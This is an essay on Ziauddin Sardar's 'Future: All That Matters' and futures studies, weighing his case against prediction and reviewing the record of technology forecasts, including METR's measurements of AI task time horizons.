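# Ziauddin Sardar's "Future: All That Matters" (2013) on forecasting and technology

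## The book and the field it introduces

*Future: All That Matters* (2013) is a short introduction to futures studies by the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar. Futures studies, also called foresight or, in older usage, futurology, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. The book came out on 25 October in the "All That Matters" series, priced at £8.99, and has 160 small illustrated pages with a bibliography. It is intended for students and the general public. Sardar's publisher describes predicting or forecasting the future as "always a perilous exercise", and says that studying the future can also help people notice risks and opportunities early and bring about a future they want.

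Sardar came to the subject from journalism. He covered science for *Nature* and *New Scientist*, worked in television, and edited *Futures*, a monthly journal of policy, planning and futures studies, from 1999 until 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ). His writing on the future began with Muslim societies, in *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* (1979). In a 2010 Five Books interview, *The best books on The Future of Islam*, he recalled that he had to invent a language for that book, and that the most common response was to ask why anyone with so many present problems should bother about the future. He also called forecasts and predictions "a very significant and important part in our world", a much warmer description than "perilous", though he said he thought of futures in the plural and cared more about shaping them than predicting them.

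He is also a long-standing critic of Western-centred accounts of the future. In *Colonising the future*, Sardar (1993) examined reference works that guided newcomers to the field. *Future Survey*, the main bibliography, covered English-language material from more than 150 book publishers and 250 journals, and its editor admitted that most of what it listed was American. The first issue of *Unesco Future Scan*, which had a global remit, contained four bibliographies with only one entry by a non-Western writer among them. Scholars cite what they find in such lists, so later work tends to repeat the omissions. These findings show what two reference works left out, but they are rather thin support for Sardar's larger claim that futures studies was becoming an instrument for pushing non-Western cultures out of the future altogether. In *Rescuing All Our Futures*, a volume he edited, Sardar (1999)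 again faults the field for too little interest in non-Western concerns, and also for too much forecasting, prediction and technology.

### Prediction, forecast and scenario

In everyday speech, people use several of the field's terms almost interchangeably, but much of the argument about forecasting depends on distinguishing them. A village school can illustrate the differences. It has 220 pupils, the roll has grown by ten a year for a decade, and the governors must decide whether to build another classroom.

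If the governors carry the line forward for five years, they get 270 pupils. This extrapolation assumes that the past rate of change will hold, so it is only as good as the reasons for thinking that whatever has added ten pupils a year will continue to do so. A governor who announces that the school will have 270 pupils in five years has made a prediction, a statement that something particular will happen. A forecast is more guarded. The governors might look at the birth register and the houses under construction, and estimate a 70 per cent chance that the school will have between 240 and 290 pupils. If it then had 300, the prediction would be wrong, but the forecast might still have been sound, because it left a 30 per cent chance of a figure outside the range. Only a run of such forecasts would show whether the governors judge probabilities well.

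A scenario is a consistent account of one way events could unfold, offered as one of several. In one scenario, the local factory closes, young families leave, and the school shrinks to 150 pupils and shares a head teacher with the next village. In another, a new railway stop brings in commuters, and one extra classroom is not nearly enough. Neither has to be likely. The governors can use the two scenarios to ask which decisions they would regret in both cases, and they may end up renting a temporary building. The idea of plural futures adds that several futures are open and that people's choices help decide among them. The villagers can welcome or fight the new houses and can campaign for the railway stop, so the number of pupils depends partly on the people trying to estimate it.

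Futurists sort these futures by how strongly they would vouch for them. Anthoni, Van Leemput and colleagues (2020), in *Futures Studies*, an entry in a reference work on research methods, set out the usual scheme:

- possible futures might happen, even if they would need knowledge nobody has yet;
- plausible futures could happen, given what people know of the world today;
- probable futures are likely to happen;
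- preferable futures ought to happen, in the judgement of whoever is choosing.

A baseline future, the one people consider most probable, is usually an extrapolation. Anthoni and colleagues warn that thinking in probabilities can leave the baseline unquestioned and make the world look more predictable than it is. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. *Scenario Development as a Basis for Formulating a Research Program*, a paper on planning agricultural research, notes that analysts often extrapolate for short-term questions about markets, but commonly use scenarios for periods of several decades because there are too many uncertainties to extrapolate.

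Writers do not use "predict" and "forecast" consistently. James Dator, who founded the futures research centre at the University of Hawaii, holds that nobody can predict *the* future but that people can forecast alternative futures. Sardar's publisher puts "predicting" and "forecasting" side by side as if both carried the same danger. An objection that defeats the governor's flat 270 may not apply to the 70 per cent range, so any argument against forecasting as such has to address both kinds of statement.

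The field's name is also a matter of debate. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined "futurology" in 1943, and businesses and the institutions of the European Union mostly prefer "foresight". Sardar, in *The Namesake* (2010), argues for "futures studies" because the plural emphasizes the diversity of futures. Inayatullah (2013), in *Futures Studies*, includes the same concern in his definition of the field, which he says studies both pictures of the future and the worldviews and myths underneath them.

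### From one future to several

In 1902 the novelist H. G. Wells used a lecture at the Royal Institution in London to call for a systematic study of the future, conducted by professors of foresight. The academic field took shape only in the late 1950s, according to Anthoni and colleagues, who cite Sardar's book for the date. Much of the early work came out of military planning. At the RAND Corporation, a think tank that served the US armed forces, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios that confronted military planners with the possible outcomes of their own decisions, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* explains. His colleagues Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert judgement, in a 1964 study of more than 100 specialists in areas such as space exploration and weapons. Helmer hoped for a general theory of prediction that would let researchers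 treat social and political problems with the confidence of physicists and chemists. Some of RAND's staff left to apply its methods to civilian problems, and businesses adopted them too. The oil company Shell became the best-known corporate user of scenarios in the 1970s, and its apparent success gave rise to a consulting industry.

A different tradition developed in France over the same years. The philosopher Gaston Berger opened a centre in Paris in 1957 for what he called *la prospective*, the opposite of retrospect, which treats the future as something people partly undergo and partly will. Bertrand de Jouvenel, also a French philosopher, founded the association Futuribles and wrote of possible futures that people would build by imagination and choice. By the late 1960s many in the field were dissatisfied with the American predictive approach (Anthoni and colleagues also cite Sardar's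 book for this). Scholars from Western and Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan founded Mankind 2000 to hold conferences on the politics of studying the future and on what anyone could know about it. The World Futures Studies Federation followed in 1973, with support from UNESCO. Andersson (2012), a history of post-war futures research, reports the writer Alvin Toffler's explanation that this new breed of intellectuals did not set out to predict the future.

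Inayatullah describes the field's whole course as a move from predicting the future, to mapping alternative futures, to shaping desired ones. This seems a fair summary of where the field's theorists put their effort, but forecasting remains part of the field. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a literature review from human-computer interaction research, still defines futures studies as covering both forecasting and foresight, and lists trend analysis among the field's tools.

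Sardar had already told a darker version of this history in his 1993 essay. There he borrows a three-phase outline from the scholars Masini and Gillwald: military research until the 1960s, then a period of influential individual thinkers, then a field that serves the organisations that commission it. He adds to each phase the West's relations with the rest of the world. In his account, the purpose of the military research was to spot trouble in newly independent countries that might drift towards the communist bloc. The environmental movement raised the field's questions in the 1960s and early 1970s. Then the rise of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC and the Iranian revolution frightened Western governments and companies into paying for futures research.

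The military sponsorship is beyond dispute, but the oil story is shakier. Sardar offers the US Office of Technology Assessment as an example of what the scare produced, but Congress created that office in 1972, a year before the Arab oil embargo and seven years before the revolution in Iran. According to *A quintuple helix model for foresight*, the energy crisis interrupted the systematic study of the future, which revived only later in the decade. Both accounts could be right if academic interest flagged while companies hired planners, and Shell's experience fits Sardar's account. *Just out of our reach*, an essay in intellectual history, traces the principle that the future is always open back to post-war debates in the Mont Pèlerin Society, a circle of free-market liberals, and the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist body. On that account, the idea of plural futures, which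 Sardar uses to oppose Western control of the future, has thoroughly Western, Cold War origins. Those origins do not make the idea false or less useful to people elsewhere, but they do mean that preferring plural futures does not by itself place a futurist outside Western thought.

### What the book contains

This account of the book's contents draws on the publisher's description, notes from Sardar's website and his research centre, readers' reviews, and the entry by Anthoni and colleagues, which cites the book for particular points. The publisher's description starts with the long history of speculation about the future and the recent arrival of a discipline devoted to it. It then turns to methods, "with the emphasis not so much on predicting specific events" as on laying out alternative paths. Next, it covers some celebrated readings of the future and case studies in which such work shaped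 policy and planning, with examples from businesses and communities, international organisations and regional institutions, and interest and lobby groups. The book closes with the reasons for studying the future, which can help people in a complex, uncertain and diverse world "recover their agency" and create the world they wish to live in.

Postnormal Times' *Futures Studies*, a reading list from Sardar's own research centre, describes the book as a concise introduction that gives a short history and concentrates on method. (The centre is named after postnormal times, his term for the present as a period of complexity, chaos and contradictions.) Anthoni and colleagues cite the book for six points. Five are historical, including the founding of Futuribles and the appeal of the new "science of the future" to government departments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. For the sixth, they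 place Sardar among those who regard knowledge of the future as contingent and stress that nobody can observe the future, so there are no facts about it to collect. The sociologist Wendell Bell, whose list of the field's assumptions they compare with this view, also accepts that there are no such facts, but ranks knowledge of the future as the most useful kind. On this evidence, the two men differ in emphasis.

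The strongest phrases, "perilous exercise" and "recover their agency", call for some caution because they come from the publisher's copy. The shorter description on Sardar's own website omits them but keeps the milder point that studying the future involves more than predicting or forecasting it. Both descriptions allow for forecasting as one part of the field.

The book also marks a change in Sardar's position since his 1993 essay. He wrote then that futures studies was not yet a discipline, and that when it became one it would be "another academic instrument for the subjugation and marginalization of non-Western cultures". By 2013 his publisher was calling it a discipline without any such warning, and Sardar, who had led one of its journals for more than a decade, was among the people who decide what newcomers read. He has since published another introduction to the field, *An Introduction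 to Futures Studies* (2026).

The book has received little public attention. Goodreads has 28 ratings, nearly half of them three stars out of five, and two written reviews. One reviewer, writing in Spanish, calls it a short introduction with a broad view and plenty of threads to follow up. The other found it vague, "practically a brochure", and complained that the examples don't show how futures studies was applied to the projects they describe. Two reviews are little evidence, but this complaint concerns the part of the book that most needs support, because a claim that studying the future restores people's agency needs cases in which someone studied the future and then decided differently as a result.

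## Sardar's case that the future cannot be predicted

The publisher of Sardar's book calls forecasting perilous and recommends laying out alternative paths, but doesn't explain what the peril is. Sardar had given his reasons three years earlier in two articles in *Futures*. *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010) argues that the world has become too complex, chaotic and contradictory for anyone to control or manage, and that "old-fashioned predictions" have no value when change is rapid and abrupt. It began as a lecture at City University, London, in October 2009, a year after the banking crash. In the other article, *The Namesake*, Sardar draws up laws for the field.

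Sardar borrowed the word "postnormal" from the philosopher Jerome Ravetz and the mathematician Silvio Funtowicz, who applied it to science in cases where the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent. When mad cow disease spread through British herds in the 1980s, for example, scientific advisers had to weigh mass slaughter against a small chance that people could catch the disease, and the government had to act before anyone could settle the matter. Sardar thinks that economics, politics and much of daily life now work like this too. He expects the condition to pass, because he sees it as an interval between an old order that no longer works and a new one that has not yet formed.

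### Complexity, chaos and contradictions

Sardar uses "complexity" to mean that every problem is tied to many others. His example is the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The Mexican town at its centre lies five miles from a giant pig farm, the farm exists because shoppers want cheap meat, and air travellers carried the virus abroad. An epidemiologist who forecasts cases from infection rates alone leaves most of this out. Sardar draws on the philosopher Paul Cilliers to explain why this matters. Any model has to simplify, or it would be a copy of the system. But the parts left out still interact with the parts kept in, and small omissions can have large effects, so nobody can say in advance how far wrong the model will be.

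Cilliers is right that forecasters cannot know in advance how much a model's omissions will matter. But they can compare past forecasts with events and learn how much the omissions usually matter, as weather forecasters do every day with models that leave out most details. His argument rules out certainty, but it is much weaker against a forecaster with a long record of known errors. It is strongest for events with few precedents, such as a new virus.

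For Sardar, chaos means that small changes can have very large consequences. In September 2000 a small group of British lorry drivers began a protest over petrol, using mobile phones to move quickly from depot to depot and stop tankers leaving. Neither the government nor the public had taken the protest seriously, but it nearly brought the country to a halt. A forecast based on the size of the group would have missed the effect of the phones. Sardar (2015), in *Postnormal Times Revisited*, adds the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then rose again just as suddenly.

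Mathematicians use "chaos" more narrowly, for systems that follow exact rules but in which two almost identical starting points drift apart exponentially. Any error in measuring the starting point grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but shorter forecasts are still possible, and averages can often be predicted further ahead. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day two years from now, but January that year will almost certainly be colder than July. Sardar mentions that the weather has always been chaotic but doesn't discuss which forecasts remain possible. He also doesn't measure how fast errors grow in a protest or a market, so his use of chaos theory is closer to an analogy than to a proof.

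Sardar's account of the financial crash also weakens his case. He calls it an accident waiting to happen and says that many experts predicted it. The economist J. K. Galbraith had warned for more than a decade before his death in 2006 that the bubble would burst. His warning was useless for timing the crash, and an investor who sold everything when he first gave it would have missed years of rising prices. Regulators still had reason to pay attention to it, because they can ask banks to hold more capital without knowing when a crash will come.

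The contradictions are opposing tendencies that operate at the same time. Sardar says that knowledge is growing quickly and so is ignorance, because new products carry risks that nobody can study until people have used them for years. He thinks the full effects of genetically modified food will show only after ten or twenty years in people's diets, so any forecast of its safety at launch lacks the most important data. Some ignorance is harder to notice. During the car industry's crisis, governments worked on rescuing manufacturers and moving them to electric and hybrid models, and hardly anyone asked what might replace the car. Even an accurate forecast of electric car sales could leave that question unanswered. In 2015 he called this kind of blind spot the "Unthought".

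Another contradiction is in the pace of change, which Sardar finds very fast in technology and close to nil in the British class system. As an example of fast change, he writes that computing power doubles every year and will be a billion times greater in 25 years. But 25 annual doublings give a factor of about 34 million, and a billion would take 30. He may have meant that the doubling would itself speed up, since he goes on to say that the rate of change is changing. Either way, he is extrapolating to make a long-range technological forecast of a very old-fashioned kind.

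Sardar attacks forecasting directly in only a few lines. In his example, the Treasury forecasts growth for the next six months, the Bank of England immediately contradicts it, and the think tanks produce other figures. He concludes that "They are all wrong and right, both and neither". But disagreement among forecasters is informative. If their figures run from 1 to 2 per cent, a chancellor can plan for slow growth, but if they run from minus 4 to plus 4, the chancellor would be wise to keep a large reserve. Sardar comes close to granting this when he adds that people must grapple with the uncertainties in the forecasts to make any sense of them, which forecasters who publish an honest range have already begun to do.

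### Four laws for the field

In "The Namesake", Sardar presents four laws of futures studies, to which he gives his own name. Each has a different bearing on prediction.

- Futures studies are *wicked*: they deal largely with complex, interconnected problems. "Wicked" is a planner's term for problems that people cannot agree how to define and that change as they try to solve them. A forecast of one quantity, such as traffic on a new road, can go wrong because drivers respond to the road.
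- They are *MAD*, for Mutually Assured Diversity, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. No single forecast should stand for everybody's future. This is a demand about whose hopes count, and a forecast could break it and still be accurate.
- They are *sceptical*: they question dominant axioms and assumptions. Applied to prediction, this means asking what a forecaster has taken for granted, above all that a trend will continue. Good forecasters ask the same thing.
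- They are *futureless*: they bear fruit largely in the present. The test of a study is what people understand or do differently now, so a scenario that never happens may still have been worth writing.

The futureless law is the most radical of these because it removes the usual way of telling good work from bad. It has some merit. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security studies institute of its own past statements about the future, makes the similar point that foresight can open up new ways of thinking, and perhaps change a policy, without being completely accurate. But the institute still checked how accurate its statements had been. A futurist who takes the law as a reason not to check needs other evidence that the work was useful.

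Sardar also objects to the word "futurology", calling it "naïve and dangerous" to pretend that the study of the future can be an exact field of inquiry (quoted in *Futurist, futurologist, foresight practitioner, visionary, foresighteer*). Masini (2010), in *Some thoughts on terminology, the past and the possible futures*, a reply in the same issue of *Futures*, shows that the objection is old. Bertrand de Jouvenel rejected "futurology" in the 1960s because it might make people believe that a science could tell them exactly what would happen. Ossip Flechtheim, who coined the word, hoped for a real science but expected it to rely heavily on interpretation and speculation. Sardar's charge fits Olaf Helmer's hopes for prediction at RAND much better than it fits Flechtheim's views.

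In another reply, *Futures-thinking and identity*, Marien (2010) agrees that "futures studies" is the best name available but denies that it names a field, a discipline or a discourse. People dispute who belongs to it and what they do. If Marien is right, the four laws describe what Sardar wants futurists to be like, and many forecasters who never accepted them are also studying the future.

### Events, probabilities and aims

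Three separate claims run together in these articles:

- nobody can predict single events;
- nobody can usefully estimate probabilities;
- prediction is the wrong aim, even where it works.

Sardar's examples make a good case that nobody can predict the trigger or timing of events like the petrol protests, but the case covers only some systems. In 2015 he wrote that a system must have networks, complexity, positive feedback and contradictions before it can go postnormal, and that many do not. The number of children who will start at a village school in four years, for example, depends mainly on births that have already happened. Sardar also defines the normal partly as "what we are able to predict and control", so postnormal systems are hard to predict by definition, and what he needs to show is which systems are postnormal. In Catalonia Today's *We have to prepare like never before*, a researcher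 who works on the idea says that their results were failing more and more often. A count of failures before and after that showed this would be excellent evidence that the times have changed, but nobody has made one.

Sardar gives much less support for his claim about probabilities. The best argument for it is the Unthought, since nobody can put a probability on something that nobody has imagined. But a forecaster can set aside some probability for surprises, though the amount will be partly a guess, and many questions, such as whether the economy will shrink next year, don't require a list of causes. Sardar himself says the spread of mad cow disease to humans was "unlikely but still conceivable". That is a rough probability, and it was the kind of information ministers needed. By February 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 164 people in Britain.

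Sardar comes closest to attacking probabilities when he discusses big data. In *The Postnormal Times Reader*, a collection that reprints the 2015 article, he says that a surge in Google searches about flu may help a company sell remedies, but that we can learn nothing from it about an imminent epidemic, because a correlation does not reveal what causes flu. This is too strong, since a forecaster can check how often past surges came before outbreaks, and Sardar allows in the same passage that reliable correlations may be useful for predicting. The searches are still weak evidence, and their link to outbreaks may shift from year to year, because healthy people who have seen the news also search for flu.

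The view that prediction is the wrong aim comes from the values behind Sardar's law about diversity, and from the complaint in his 1999 volume that the field had given up exploring alternatives for a "single, myopic vision". It does not depend on complexity or chaos, so someone who holds it can accept that forecasters are often right and still object that the most likely future gets attention that a better one deserves. This worry seems reasonable to me.

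Sardar's argument gives nobody a reason to stop forecasting, because people who want a particular future need to know how likely their plans are to work. Villagers campaigning for a railway stop, for example, would want to know whether trains bring in families.

In practice Sardar predicts a good deal. He wrote in 2015 that his theory "ought to have some predictive element", and he looked ten to fifteen years ahead, to what he calls the extended present, while cautioning that a trend is not destiny. Some of his predictions proved right. He expected algorithms to move into recruitment, benefits and student assessment, and in 2020 England's exam regulator used one to calculate school-leaving grades, until protests made ministers drop it. Other predictions are hard to judge. He wrote that it is only a matter of time before capitalism reaches the edge of chaos and either collapses or turns into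 something more viable. This prediction has no date and allows two opposite outcomes, so almost nothing could count against it. The 2010 article went further, predicting that unless people changed their ways, the next pandemic or economic meltdown would "spell the end of civilisation as we know it". Covid-19 killed millions of people, but civilisation survived with its markets and consumer habits largely intact.

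### The critics of 2011

The 2010 article drew replies almost at once. Cubitt, Hassan and Volkmer (2010) objected in *Postnormal network futures* that Sardar had left out the role of knowledge, which is moving from individuals into technical networks. This matters for prediction because the networks that spread a panic can also carry early news of it. *Futures* then published a special issue on postnormal times in 2011, and Sardar answered three of his critics four years later.

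Rakesh Kapoor argued that the theory is Western and that the world looks very different from New Delhi. He said that large parts of India, Asia, Africa and South America have never been modern, and that many Indian villages lacked electricity, clean water and health care. Sardar replied that the theory is neither Western nor Eastern, that economic shocks and climate change cross every border, and that the shift of power towards countries like India is itself postnormal. He conceded that some parts of the world have not gone postnormal, but maintained that any of them can.

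The concession is the best part of Sardar's answer, but it weakens his case because it narrows a claim about the age to one about particular systems, which he would have to examine one at a time. Kapoor has the stronger argument on the charge of Westernness. The "normal" that Sardar described to his London audience had steady growth, trusted banks and secure, cohesive communities. These conditions were never normal in much of rural India, so their disappearance can't define the present there.

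Sam Cole mocked the three Cs as "Alliterative Logic", and suggested that people theorise in alliterative threes when they have no empirical connection between their ideas. Sardar answered that researchers had spent decades gathering evidence on postnormal science, and that evidence of the world's complexity was overwhelming. He then added many recent examples: Tunisia's dictator fell in 28 days, Bitcoin dropped from $213 to $63 in eight days and later reached $1,200, and an Icelandic volcano stopped much of Europe's air traffic for over a week.

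These events were sudden, but Sardar chose them for that reason. To show that the times have changed, he would need to compare them with events in earlier decades and with the many things that stayed much the same. In 1914, long before social media, the assassination of an archduke led to a world war within weeks. Cole is therefore right to complain about the evidence, though the alliteration is irrelevant. Sardar has a stronger reply to Cole's confidence that humanity's knowledge will see it through. He quotes the writer Merryl Wyn Davies, who points out that having solved past problems does not guarantee solving the next ones. This is a fair objection to extrapolation, and it applies equally to anyone who expects present crises to keep getting worse.

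Jay Gary was more sympathetic. He thought the theory needed further work and a more robust framework, and Sardar agreed. *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times* (Sardar and Sweeney, 2016) later set out a method for exploring alternative futures. Sardar rejected Gary's suggestion that the world had entered an "Omega phase", the stage in the ecologist C. S. Holling's cycle when a system's built-up structure collapses. He said he had chosen "postnormal" partly because it "avoids apocalyptic tones". The word does avoid them, but his warning about the end of civilisation is hard to reconcile with that aim. The framework also still lacked a threshold in 2015. Sardar listed the conditions for going postnormal but did not say how much networking or feedback is enough, so an analyst could not use the framework to tell beforehand which systems were about to become unpredictable.

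## The case for technological forecasting, and its record

Most plans depend on an estimate of what is likely, even if it is unwritten. Suppose the village governors can build an extra classroom now for £300,000, or wait and pay £500,000 to build one in a hurry if the children turn up. The average cost of waiting is £500,000 multiplied by the chance that they will need the room, so building now is cheaper on average if that chance is above 60 per cent. Scenarios of a growing village and a shrinking one show how either choice could go wrong, but the governors still don't know whether the chance is above 60 per cent. The rented building would work tolerably either way, but flexibility usually costs something, and how much it is worth paying also depends on how likely each scenario is.

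People can also check a probability afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better by always saying 50 per cent. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

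A set of scenarios with no probabilities is much harder to prove wrong. If a futurist describes one world where solar power takes over, another where it stalls and a third where governments ration electricity, almost anything that happens will resemble one of them. Events can still fall outside the whole set, as they would have for an airline whose 2018 scenarios all assumed that people would keep flying, but a futurist can make this less likely by adding more scenarios. Scenarios might still improve decisions, and a researcher could check by comparing planners who used them with planners who didn't. Scenario writers could also answer most of the objection by attaching probabilities, which would turn the set into a forecast.

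### Extrapolation and the Delphi method

Extrapolation starts with something measurable, such as the price of solar panels per watt. The forecaster collects past values and looks for a steady pattern. In many technologies the percentage change is steady, so the forecaster plots the values on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. A quantity that now stands at Q and doubles every d months will be Q × 2^(t/d) after t months, so something that doubles every year will be eight times as large in three years. Finally, the forecaster works out how much the slope could vary given the scatter in the data, and reports a range.

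That range covers uncertainty about what the trend has been, but not about whether it will continue. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the technology approaches a limit. Forecasters can rarely tell the two apart from early data. The cruising speed of airliners rose for decades until the jets of around 1960, and most airliners today fly no faster.

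RAND's Delphi method is most useful where there is no good series of data. An organiser sends a panel of experts the same questions, such as the year in which robots will do most household cleaning, and they answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer and the range that covers the middle half, and asks the people outside that range for their reasons. In the next round, the experts read those reasons, still without names, and may revise their answers. After a few rounds the answers usually settle, and the organiser reports the final median and spread. For example, if five experts begin with 2030, 2034, 2036, 2045 and 2070, the median is 2036. The expert who said 2070 might explain that robots cope badly with stairs, and the others might then move to later dates.

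Anonymity keeps a panel from deferring to its most senior member. But members can drift towards the median because they dislike being the odd one out, so close agreement in the final round is rather weak evidence that they are right. Extra rounds also cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn, who made his name with scenarios, also produced one of the best-known lists of technology forecasts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, they independently rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come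 true, to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

The best-rated items included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Nuclear excavation illustrates that it is often easier to forecast what a technology can do than whether people will want it. American engineers had already blown a huge crater in the Nevada desert with a buried bomb in 1962, but fallout and public opposition made the technique unattractive.

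Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each item was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that about that many would come true, they expected roughly twice as many successes as they got. They also said that the book was not an attempt to predict, which makes their confidence harder to judge. Muehlhauser adopts the harsher reading because they gave odds of up to five to one, or 83 per cent, to a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, so they must have given the hundred "very likely" items higher odds. This seems right, and it makes the list a forecast despite their disclaimer.

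Albright's most interesting finding is that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than about 50 per cent. He attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which were already visible in 1967, and recommends that forecasters look for similar trends elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but he found it after seeing the scores, and one of the nine fields had to score highest. The computing items may also have been easier. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell which successes would have seemed obvious at the time.

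### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a test with comparison groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-year.

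Both groups badly underestimated AI, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Their largest error was on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so the errors are closer to one large misjudgement than to four separate ones.

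In climate technology, by contrast, forecasters expected too much progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A planner therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts are always too optimistic about new technology, or always too cautious.

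A comparison group of educated members of the public still did worse than the forecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, as a Delphi organiser does, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result is a good reason to start from the trend where one exists, but it is weaker evidence about technologies that change fast.

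### A worked example: AI time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has published a trend for one fast-changing quantity, the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

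In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon would double 2.9 times in the 611 days between the paper's publication and 20 November 2026, reaching about seven hours (59 minutes × 2^2.9). Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to models from 2024 alone, which gave a much shorter doubling time. They revised that second figure in a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. All the extrapolations below start from 59 minutes.

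| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon implied for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 212 days | 7 hours |
| Same, slow end of the interval | 249 days | 5 hours |
| Same, fast end of the interval | 171 days | 12 hours |
| 2024 models only, first version | 104 days | 58 hours |
| 2024 models only, later version | 143 days | 19 hours |

On that day METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This is nearly four times the central extrapolation and well above its range, so the long-run trend underestimated progress. Reaching 27 hours took almost five doublings, about one every four months.

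The extrapolation was still right about the shape of the growth, which mattered more than the error in its pace. GPT-2, the leading model of 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A straight line on an ordinary scale from there to 59 minutes would have reached about an hour and a quarter by November 2026. Choosing which years to fit was harder. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but warned that extrapolating from so few models would not be robust. The true figure fell between their two estimates from 2024 models, and those estimates differ by a factor of three.

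Some of the gap could come from the change of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set and testing software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, though the models had not changed. If the new tasks had inflated the November figure by 55 per cent, the comparable horizon would be about 17 hours, still above the range. Harder tasks could equally have lowered the November figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation tested. The acceleration is therefore probably real, though the 27-hour figure is rough.

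It is also surprising given Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Several models from 2023 and 2024 were passing through this easy stretch, which would have been a good reason to expect slower growth afterwards.

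A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, did better. In January 2026 she started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised it to 24 in case growth had sped up. She put the middle 60 per cent of her probability between about 15 and 40 hours. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set had few tasks left that were hard enough. November's figure is close to her January forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks are new, but it suggests that she should have revised her forecast less after one striking but imprecise result.

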